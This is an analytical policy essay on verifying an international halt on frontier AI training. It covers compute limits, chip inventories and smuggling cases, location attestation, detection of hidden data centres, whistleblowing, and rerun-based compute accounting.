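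Finally, a developer can leave the weights unchanged and use more computing for each answer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) works from the hypothesis that performance depends on the product of training and inference computing, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. If that is right, a model trained at the 10^24 limit could match one trained with ten times as much by using ten times the computing on every answer. This would be affordable for a few important problems but too expensive for a service with millions of users. The tradeoff probably also gets worse at the extremes, but it means a halt on training does not freeze what existing models can achieve.

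### Lowering the limit

One remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a procedure to do this. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by an expert panel, and note that the European Commission can already change the EU's thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. To decide how far to lower the limit, they would run models through a broad set of capability tests and lower it when a model reaches a given score with less computing than earlier models needed.

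The MIRI treaty could supply some of the evidence for this. Officials would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could see how good models of a known size were becoming. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States or China could veto it. Verification of the biological weapons treaty has been stuck for decades, partly because a few governments can block any change. If the limit instead fell every year unless both powers agreed to stop it, either one could use its veto to keep the limit falling.

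Each reduction makes the verifier's job harder, however, because more sites can break a lower limit, and sooner. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, to slow the improvement in methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This ban has more in common with the biological treaty than with the test ban, because a new algorithm fits in a short document and a researcher may find it while doing work the proposed treaty allows. The proposed treaty's numerical limits depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues kept the same limits in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

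### Inference only, or checked training as well

A ban on all training would avoid many of these disputes about size, and it attracted serious support in 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under Plan A, the United States and China would declare their computing and pause all new training while existing models kept running. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the likely check as "inference-only verification". Training would resume after a long negotiation.

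The case for starting with inference is that it is regular. The owner can register a fixed set of approved models, and the verifier then only has to check that the chips are running those. Inference also moves much less data than training. A text answer is a few kilobytes, whereas in ordinary training, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, and one full update to a trillion weights is about a terabyte at one byte each. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that text can get out easily but training updates cannot. The limit would only have to slow training. If one chip in a thousand escaped monitoring, slowing the other 999 by a factor of a thousand would leave them together about as useful for secret training as the hidden one, and further restrictions would add little.

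Training is harder to check. One method is to rerun part of the work and compare the results, which normally requires the chips to give identical answers each time. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* accepts that engineers have achieved this for one model's inference, but calls it a nightmare to demand it of every training run on a fleet. The reader expects developers to move serious work off monitored chips in response. This may be too pessimistic, since Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trains models reproducibly and reports a slowdown of about 5 per cent. But its own software is much easier to control than the software of every developer in two rival countries.

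Critics of an inference-only rule object that inference is no longer harmless. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models progress in training methods and in inference methods as two parallel processes. Better models speed up both, and more efficient inference supplies more automated labour for research on training. A halt would freeze the amount of computing used for training but would not stop this loop. Developers could use existing models throughout the halt to devise better training methods, and the first run afterwards would produce a much more powerful model than its size suggested. Amodei argues that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, which makes this a present concern.

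AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors from both countries inside the companies instead. They would have wide access to the labs and could read internal messages and work logs. They would audit the jobs that use the most computing, watch how much inference a company spends on its own research, and limit how long AI agents work unsupervised. Some training could continue under their supervision, with limits on post-training. This needs no new technology, whereas the monitoring equipment for Plan A is one to two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

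The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that neither a model's total FLOP nor the split between training and inference is enough to catch secret development, and that a verifier needs evidence of each individual computation. It considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest breach to catch, and argues that a system that could catch this would also catch secret training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that cryptography could let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the run itself. If either method worked at full scale, the case for banning all training because it is hard to check would largely disappear.

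Until then, allowing training under inspection exposes more of the inspected party's secrets than an inference-only rule would. Inspectors who read a rival's training code learn the methods that make a fixed limit less effective over time, and they can take that knowledge home. But an inference-only rule gives up the new medical and scientific models that training under inspection could still produce.

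An inference-only limit therefore looks better as an opening rule than as a permanent one. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would probably collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps in worse political conditions, and that a secret project would have more chance to succeed the longer the pause lasted. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades and would allow small training runs throughout, but they warn that it must also control inference if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists. An agreement made that late would have to check what every large group of chips was being used for, which is much more intrusive than checking that none of them was training.

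## Counting AI chips and finding hidden ones

A verifier can check only the chips it knows about, so verifying a halt begins with an inventory. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and treating the search for secret data centres as a backup. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, whereas the most advanced chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Developers are also learning to train one model across several buildings, so a list of large buildings is becoming less useful for identifying who could complete a banned run.

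### The world's stock

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, publishes the most complete public estimates of AI chip sales and ownership. It counts chips in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold so far at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. In April 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Google had about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

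The AI chip capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the whole stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million by the end of this year.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned about 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to sites in the United States and about 10 per cent to China. An inspectorate could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing by dealing with five firms, all under one government, but the rest would be harder.

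These figures are estimated from sales and don't show how many chips are working. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder. Weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. At the growth rate above, the stock was gaining roughly 1.5 million H100 equivalents a month at the end of 2025, so a one-month lag changes the total by 15 times the number of chips needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. Epoch AI can also only group the owners of a significant minority of chips as "Other".

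Estimates for single companies are no more precise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, with 90 per cent confidence. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power use over several years, so it should be one of the easier companies to estimate.

### From the factory to the register

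Nobody keeps a central record of AI chips and their owners. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in under a year. Every operator would report how many AI chips it has and where they are, and would update the record whenever it sold or moved any chips.

The verifier would compare those reports with what the factories produce. An H100 is made from a silicon die of 814 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 60 such dies, some of which will have defects. A factory that processed 10,000 wafers would make about 600,000 dies, of which 360,000 would work if the yield was 60 per cent and 480,000 if it was 80 per cent. Manufacturers guard their yields closely, so a verifier who counted only wafers could be unsure whether 120,000 of the chips existed.

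Packaging plants are a better place to count. They mount each good die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the data the chip is working on, and each finished chip leaves the plant as a separate object with its own serial number. Inspectors could check the total against the memory supply, since an H100 uses five stacks and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of them. They would also have to see defective parts destroyed, or a plant could record good chips as rejects.

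A halt would need these checks inside China too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, and American export records don't cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. Even a manufacturer that follows the rules can be unaware of who its customer is. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a TSMC die inside, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei.

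A state might also build a secret chip factory, but this is probably the verifier's smallest concern. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking those machines would probably be enough to prevent covert production for years.

Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones, because there are millions of them and many passed through several resellers. The verifier would have to trace them through manufacturers' sales records, owners' reports and intelligence. The MIRI treaty's 16-chip rule would then bring all but the smallest groups of chips into declared sites. Inspectors would have far fewer buildings to visit, and owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

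Inspectors at a declared site don't need to check every chip. Suppose a site declares 100,000 and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 per cent

The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. As a rule of thumb, it is about three divided by that share. To detect that 1,000 of the 20 million chips on a world register were missing, they would have to check about 60,000, which is a lot of work but possible. After the count, they could seal the racks and put cameras on the exits to avoid repeating it at every visit.

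Sampling tests only the chips on the list, however. It would reveal nothing about a chip that its owner never declared.

### How chips go missing

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, and the results are the best available evidence on how well anyone can track such chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warns that such estimates are very uncertain because they extrapolate from the little over ten smuggling schemes caught so far.

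If the 450,000 smuggled chips were as fast as H100s and a state gathered them in one place, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than a week. For a halt, that matters more than Epoch AI's point that smuggling on this scale does little to close the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American companies, which own millions of chips each.

The best-documented attempt to recount AI chips involved Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, Nvidia found about 86,000. The other 50,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months if they were all H100s.

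Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. After a year of questions from Nvidia and the US government, with a cooperative host country, the public still cannot tell whether 50,000 chips went to China or sat in a warehouse, and inspectors in a rival state would have less help.

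The case also shows that counting chips by location can miss who is using them. Renting chips in Singapore or Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally legal, and those chips were in their recorded locations. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing. A halt would therefore have to cover third countries, since a state could otherwise open its own data centres to inspectors and train on rented machines elsewhere.

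### Asking a chip where it is

Inspections are expensive, and chips can be moved the day after inspectors leave. Location attestation is a cheaper way to check where chips are between visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

The timing limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

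maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal takes one millisecond to travel through fibre from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, because winding cables, network equipment and the chip's own processing all add delay, but this delay cannot make the chip look closer than it is. A verifier worried about radio links, which are faster than fibre, can use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which gives a limit of 150 kilometres. Measuring from several servers in different places narrows the area further.

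This works well for export controls, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 20 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre. A chip that answers in three milliseconds is in the region, as its owner claims. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to fake, and works best alongside a central register of chips.

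Verifying a halt requires more, because most of the chips in question are legally in their owners' own countries. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location attestation at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A chip in a secret hall across town from its declared data centre would pass the test. Seals and cameras are therefore needed to show that chips have not left the building, because location attestation can confirm only that they have not left the region.

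The method depends entirely on the secret key, because the server checks only that a correct signature arrives in time. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server, and the verifier would conclude that the chip was there while it was running somewhere else. H100s already contain such a key. Scher and Thiergart think the most capable states could probably extract it, since nobody appears to have tested the chips against attackers that capable, and a state that owns the chips can work on them in its own laboratories for as long as it likes.

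They estimate that new chips with much stronger protection are at least two years away. It would be faster to put each existing chip and a small secure processor together in a casing that disables the chip if opened. They allow one to two years to develop this and another year to manufacture and fit it. The verifier would need to get hold of every chip once, and each side would have to trust that the other had not built in a secret way to read the key.

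Chips that do not respond are also a problem. A chip cannot respond while it is switched off, broken or disconnected, and a smuggled chip may never respond. If 1 per cent of a fleet of a million chips stopped responding in a month for ordinary reasons, inspectors would have 10,000 cases to explain.

CSET still rates timed signals highly. Its researchers compared five ways of locating chips: visits, inspection of chips that owners post back, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic location by satellite, network or timing. They judged that only visits and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. But the simulations concern smugglers evading American export rules, so they don't show how well timed signals would work against a government that could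 attack the keys of its own chips.

Some of this is now in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, must run its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort on export controls. The software combines readings from the servers with signal delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

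Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with some way of detecting diversion. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

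*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. The bill is not yet law, but on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

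That version also lets the department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal background, objects that scheduled inspections give the owner time to move chips. The objection is sound, and it would be stronger for a halt, where the owner might be a government.

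### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Chips that a state keeps off the register still need a site and power. At the earlier rate of 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, a hidden hall of 50,000 would draw about 75 megawatts, as much as a small city, and give off nearly all of it as heat. Scher and Thiergart think a direct search for sites might work if only groups of more than 50,000 chips mattered. For smaller groups, they expect it to be too easy to hide AI chips among other computers or build a data centre unnoticed.

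Satellite images are the obvious way to start. Epoch AI's researchers use them to estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment on its roof and grounds, then compare the result with building permits and company statements. Amanda Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that by July they had listed more than 60 very large sites, some unfinished, together amounting to about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's AI computing. The researchers were looking mostly for buildings whose owners had announced them and were not trying to find every site.

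Only three of the sites are in China. China may have few large sites, or its sites may be harder to find because researchers abroad can't rely on local permits and press reports. Images alone can't show which explanation is right.

Heat cameras can show whether a known site is using more power than claimed. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air. The city's mayor had said that 15 of the site's 35 gas turbines were running, but the images showed heat from 33. The group knew where to look, and its aircraft could fly close. Finding an unknown site from orbit is much harder, because factories and ordinary data centres also give off heat and power use is a clue only to a site's size.

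Electricity records are better at disproving a cover story. In March 2026, American prosecutors brought a case in which a Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An order can therefore look suspicious before anyone has found a chip, because the buyer has nowhere to run the servers. The same comparison would work for a state's declarations, but a government controls its own grid data, and a site with its own generators may not appear in that data.

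Trade records have been more useful than satellites for finding hidden chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $34,000 a chip, the average price of Megaspeed's purchases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips, almost enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. Countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods in transit or different categories, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

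Company and procurement records can show some of the ways chips reach their users. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users. They include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Much of this evidence exists because Chinese buyers and customs officers had no reason to hide it, since they were breaking American rules, not Chinese ones. Under a halt, the Chinese and American governments would both be parties, and either could stop publishing its records if it wanted to cheat.

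Intelligence agencies can learn what a government doesn't publish by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages and breaking into networks. There is little public evidence of how well this works on data centres. The US Commerce Department uses intelligence along with licensing data, tips from industry and visits to buyers. Feldgoise says the department catches some smuggling rings this way but still struggles with AI chips.

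### Who would tell

A data centre needs electricians, network engineers and people to replace broken parts, and any of them might talk. The MIRI treaty offers rewards and protection to people who report secret work. A 2025 US Senate bill would pay informants a share of the fines in export-control cases. Scher and Thiergart also suggest interviewing staff, which would let a nervous employee speak without having to seek out an inspector.

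The logic is that large secrets need many people. If n people know about a project and each has a chance q of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 10,000 insiders has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a project in a year, exposure is practically certain. But the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that q is far lower. If the programme averaged 30,000 workers, half its peak, over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, it had one defector in 480,000 years of work, so q was about one in 500,000. At that rate, a project with 10,000 insiders would have only a 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

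The figure is probably too low for a modern project. Soviet workers had no reward to hope for and could rarely travel abroad, many did not know what their institute was for, and they did not carry phones as people do now. Still, q may be tiny in a state that punishes leaks severely, and treaty protections would do little for someone who can't leave the country. Whistleblower schemes seem likely to work better in the United States than in China. The Chinese government could reasonably see that as an advantage, and American critics of a treaty would certainly call it a flaw.

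### Training across many small sites

The easiest sites to miss are small ones, such as a few racks in an ordinary data centre, a converted industrial building, a laboratory on a military base where inspectors can't go, or a store of unpowered chips. One small site can't complete a large run in a reasonable time, but several together might.

In distributed training, each site, or node, holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The nodes exchange updates to the weights and continue training from the combined result. Researchers have found ways to compress these updates and exchange them less often than an ordinary cluster does, which makes slower connections usable but training somewhat less efficient.

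This made MIRI's draft treaty harder to enforce. The draft counted chips as one cluster toward its 16-H100 limit if links faster than 25 gigabits a second joined them, or if they worked together over any network. A secret network of small nodes was therefore illegal, but an inspector who found one node would see a group of chips below the limit, and its owner could deny that it was connected to any others.

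MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to extrapolate their results to larger networks than anyone has tried. The findings led MIRI to add a limit on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would now need registration even if it was below the limit on computing power. Some chips have more memory for their speed than an H100 does, so a node built from them could hold a larger model without crossing the old limit. MIRI calculates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and increases the number of nodes it needs fivefold.

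MIRI thinks nobody is likely to build and run such a network in secret. States would already have located a very large share of all chips, leaving few to divert. The network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and repair it, so somebody would probably report it. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site at short notice and might find evidence there that led them to the other nodes.

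This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run, though it depends heavily on the assumption that people talk. It is much weaker near the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Five nodes of 16 H100s each could reach that limit in about a year, or perhaps two after losses from slow connections, and five sites don't need thousands of technicians. The gain from a run of that size is modest today, since many larger models already exist, but it grows as training methods improve.

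### The balance

Nuclear inspectors call their check for a shortfall of material a materials balance. For chips it would be

unaccounted for = made − declared − destroyed or failed

Suppose a halt had begun at the end of 2025. The production total below comes from Epoch AI's estimates, and the other numbers are illustrative. The errors assume that chipmakers open their records to inspection.

| H100 equivalents | Amount | Error |
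|---|---|---|
| Made | 20,000,000 | ±200,000 (1 per cent) |
| Declared | 18,900,000 | very small after sampling |
| Destroyed or failed | 800,000 | ±200,000 (25 per cent) |
| Unaccounted for | 300,000 | ±280,000 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares, or about 280,000, so the true number missing could be between 20,000 and 580,000. With outside estimates alone, even an optimistic error of 10 per cent would give a range of about two million either way.

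At 40 per cent of peak speed, a banned run needs far fewer chips than that:

| Size of the run | Chips to finish in about 29 days | As a share of the 20 million made |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

A balance with an error of 280,000 could not reliably reveal either. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at the largest plants. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount their checks aim to detect. The inspectors use seals and cameras to make up for this.

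Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas a plant handles plutonium dissolved in tanks and can only measure it. Errors in a chip count therefore come mostly from missing paperwork, and inspectors can reduce them. If owners had to hand over every failed chip before removing it from the register, the error in counting failed chips would nearly disappear for future failures. Registering each new chip at the packaging plant would do the same for future production. Neither measure would help with chips that resellers passed on before the register began, and these would remain a threat until they wore out. Making more registered chips in the meantime would reduce the unregistered share of the total, but the threat of a banned run depends on how many unregistered chips there are.

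How much the verifier can infer from the gap depends on the compute limit. To run 100,000 missing chips for a month, a state would need about 150 megawatts of power, and satellites and grid records are best at finding sites of that size. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a month-long run takes only 1,000 chips and about 1.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. The balance would not reveal that 1,000 chips were missing, and satellite images would show nothing unusual.

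## Accounting for the computing done on declared chips

An owner who declares all their chips can still use them for a banned run, since nobody outside the building can see what they are computing. The usual answer is compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computing the declared chips could have done and subtracts the work it has checked. If the remainder is too small for a banned run, the verifier can rule out a secret run on those chips without having to recognise one.

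Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the accounting into two claims that need evidence: that the chips did the declared work, and that they did no other large-scale work. Rerunning a sample of the declared work is good evidence for the first claim, but the second is much harder to show.

### From snapshots to full logs

The approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that software built into each chip save a snapshot of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints of their snapshots, and ask the owner which training run had produced each one. The random timing would prevent the owner from swapping in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

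Smaller banned runs require far more inspections. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that inspectors could catch a run of about 10^26 FLOP with 90 per cent probability by examining 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP), they would have to examine 24,300. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP hidden anywhere in a fleet of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the nuclear inspectorate had in 2021. That fleet is within the range of today's world stock. Enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take roughly ten times as many inspectors.

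The weak point is that the owner's chips record the evidence. Shavit accepted that a determined government could tamper with them and relied on inspectors to spot physical damage. Baker and colleagues kept the reruns but looked for records that don't rely on the chips being secure, such as copies of the traffic between chips and readings from power meters. They found plausible solutions to each problem they identified, though many of the devices still need to be built or stress-tested.

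### The procedure

Later designs replace occasional snapshots with a log of all the work:

1. The operator logs each job, including the model and software, the inputs and outputs, the chips involved and the time.
2. A program turns each entry into a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the entry. Nobody can work back from the hash to the entry, so the operator can send the hashes to the verifier and keep the entries private.
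3. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching entries to a sealed rerun site.
4. Machines at the site recompute the hashes, to confirm that these are the entries the operator originally logged, and rerun the jobs.
5. The machines compare the new results with the logged ones and report only whether they match.

The operator has to commit to an entry before knowing whether the verifier will pick it. Shavit adds that the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that the verifier can also return to old entries with better software, so a forger would have to prepare for tests that nobody has written yet. Under that design, an operator who can't produce an entry matching its hash fails at once, but a rerun that gives a different result leads to an investigation,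 because the cause may be a technical fault.

Rerunning an entire training run to check it would take as much computing as the original, so the operator saves checkpoints (full copies of the weights) along the way, and the site reruns only randomly chosen segments between consecutive checkpoints. Shorter segments take less computing to rerun but require more storage, because the operator must save checkpoints more often. If a 30-day run saved a 10-terabyte checkpoint every minute, rerunning 300 segments would repeat only 0.7 per cent of the work, but the checkpoints would take up 432 petabytes. Hourly checkpoints would take up about 7 petabytes, but rerunning 300 segments would repeat more than 40 per cent of the work.

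A dishonest operator might also forge a training record that appears to lead to the right weights. Researchers have done this against earlier versions of the method, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. If every run must start from random weights generated by a published formula, the operator can't pass off one long run as several short ones. Committing to the training data in advance also makes forgery harder, but Shavit saw no obvious way to apply this to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training.

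### How much can go unchecked

The verifier has to assume that a cheat would use the unchecked time perfectly, so the calculation uses a chip's peak speed and not the 40 per cent that served for ordinary runs in earlier examples. For 10,000 H100s over 30 days:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If the verifier can account for 95 per cent of the chips' time, the other 5 per cent could still supply 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a month. At that rate, a secret run would take about 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight months to reach 10^25 and more than six years to reach 10^26.

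So a figure like 95 per cent means little without the size of the fleet and the limit. This table gives the largest share of chip time that could go unchecked for a year without leaving room for a banned run:

| H100s | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 32% | All of it |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.032% | 0.32% | 3.2% |

At the 10^26 limit, rough accounting is enough for all but the biggest sites. At the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips would have to account for 99.97 per cent of the chips' time, which no industrial accounting system is likely to manage.

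The unchecked remainders at different sites also add up. In the last section's illustrative balance, owners had declared 18.9 million chips and 300,000 were missing. If 5 per cent of the declared chips' time went unchecked, that would equal the time of another 945,000 chips. A cheat would have trouble combining time scattered over many sites, but could add some of it to the output of hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by checking declared and hidden computing each against half the overall limit.

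The verifier also has to decide whether to count operations or hours. Counting operations is badly misleading, because an honest run at 40 per cent of peak speed leaves 60 per cent of the theoretical total unused. At the 10,000-chip site, this alone would seem to leave room for a run of 10^24 FLOP every two days. If the verifier counts chip time instead, an hour of checked work accounts for an hour of chip time, but this is safe only if the chips could not have done other work in the gaps. An operator could declare a job that uses deliberately slow software, run it faster, and use the time saved for something else. To detect this, the verifier would need a way to calculate how fast a given job could run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. No such tool exists yet, and Baker and colleagues list it as a research problem.

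### How many reruns

Let f be the share of the log that is false and n the number of entries the verifier reruns. If every false entry fails its rerun, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the log is false, 100 random reruns have a 99.4 per cent chance of detecting it. If 1 per cent is false, 300 reruns have about a 95 per cent chance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a 96 per cent chance of detecting 0.1 per cent with 3,200 reruns. As with counting chips, the number of reruns needed hardly depends on the size of the log. However, each entry's chance of being selected must be proportional to its chip time, or an operator could put all the false work into one enormous entry that the verifier would probably miss.

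Even if 300 reruns all match, the verifier can be only about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the log is false. In the earlier example, a false 1 per cent would raise the possible remainder from 5 per cent to nearly 6, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit into about 19 days instead of 23.

The formula also assumes that rerunning a computation always exposes a false entry. If a rerun exposes one only one time in ten, the verifier needs ten times as many reruns for the same result, and no number is enough against a forgery that always passes.

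Sampling can test only work that appears in the log. If an operator leaves a job out, there is no entry to sample, and the site could pass every rerun while its supposedly idle chips trained a banned model. Making the log complete requires instruments that the operator doesn't control, which the next section covers.

### Results that do not repeat exactly

Rerunning a job may not give exactly the same answer, even when everyone is honest. Chips round their numbers, so the order of additions can affect the total. On a calculator that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that AI chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest for the number of requests they are handling, so an answer can depend on how busy the service was.

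The differences start small but can change a word, and every later word depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).

One solution is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the verifier run the operator's finished answer through its own copy of the model and work out which token that copy would have picked at each step, given the same random numbers. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process all the tokens at once. The verifier then measures how far each of the operator's tokens falls short of its own copy's choice, and compares the average with the range that honest set-ups produce. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched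 exactly. With 300 tokens, the test detected almost perfectly when an operator had substituted a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight. If the operator also supplied fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. But those fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text, since an operator could compute them for any text.

Subtle changes were harder to detect when the operator and the verifier used different chips. For one of the two models tested, a slight increase in the randomness of the answers was hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two types of Nvidia chip. A verifier who allows for many kinds of hardware has to accept a wider range of results.

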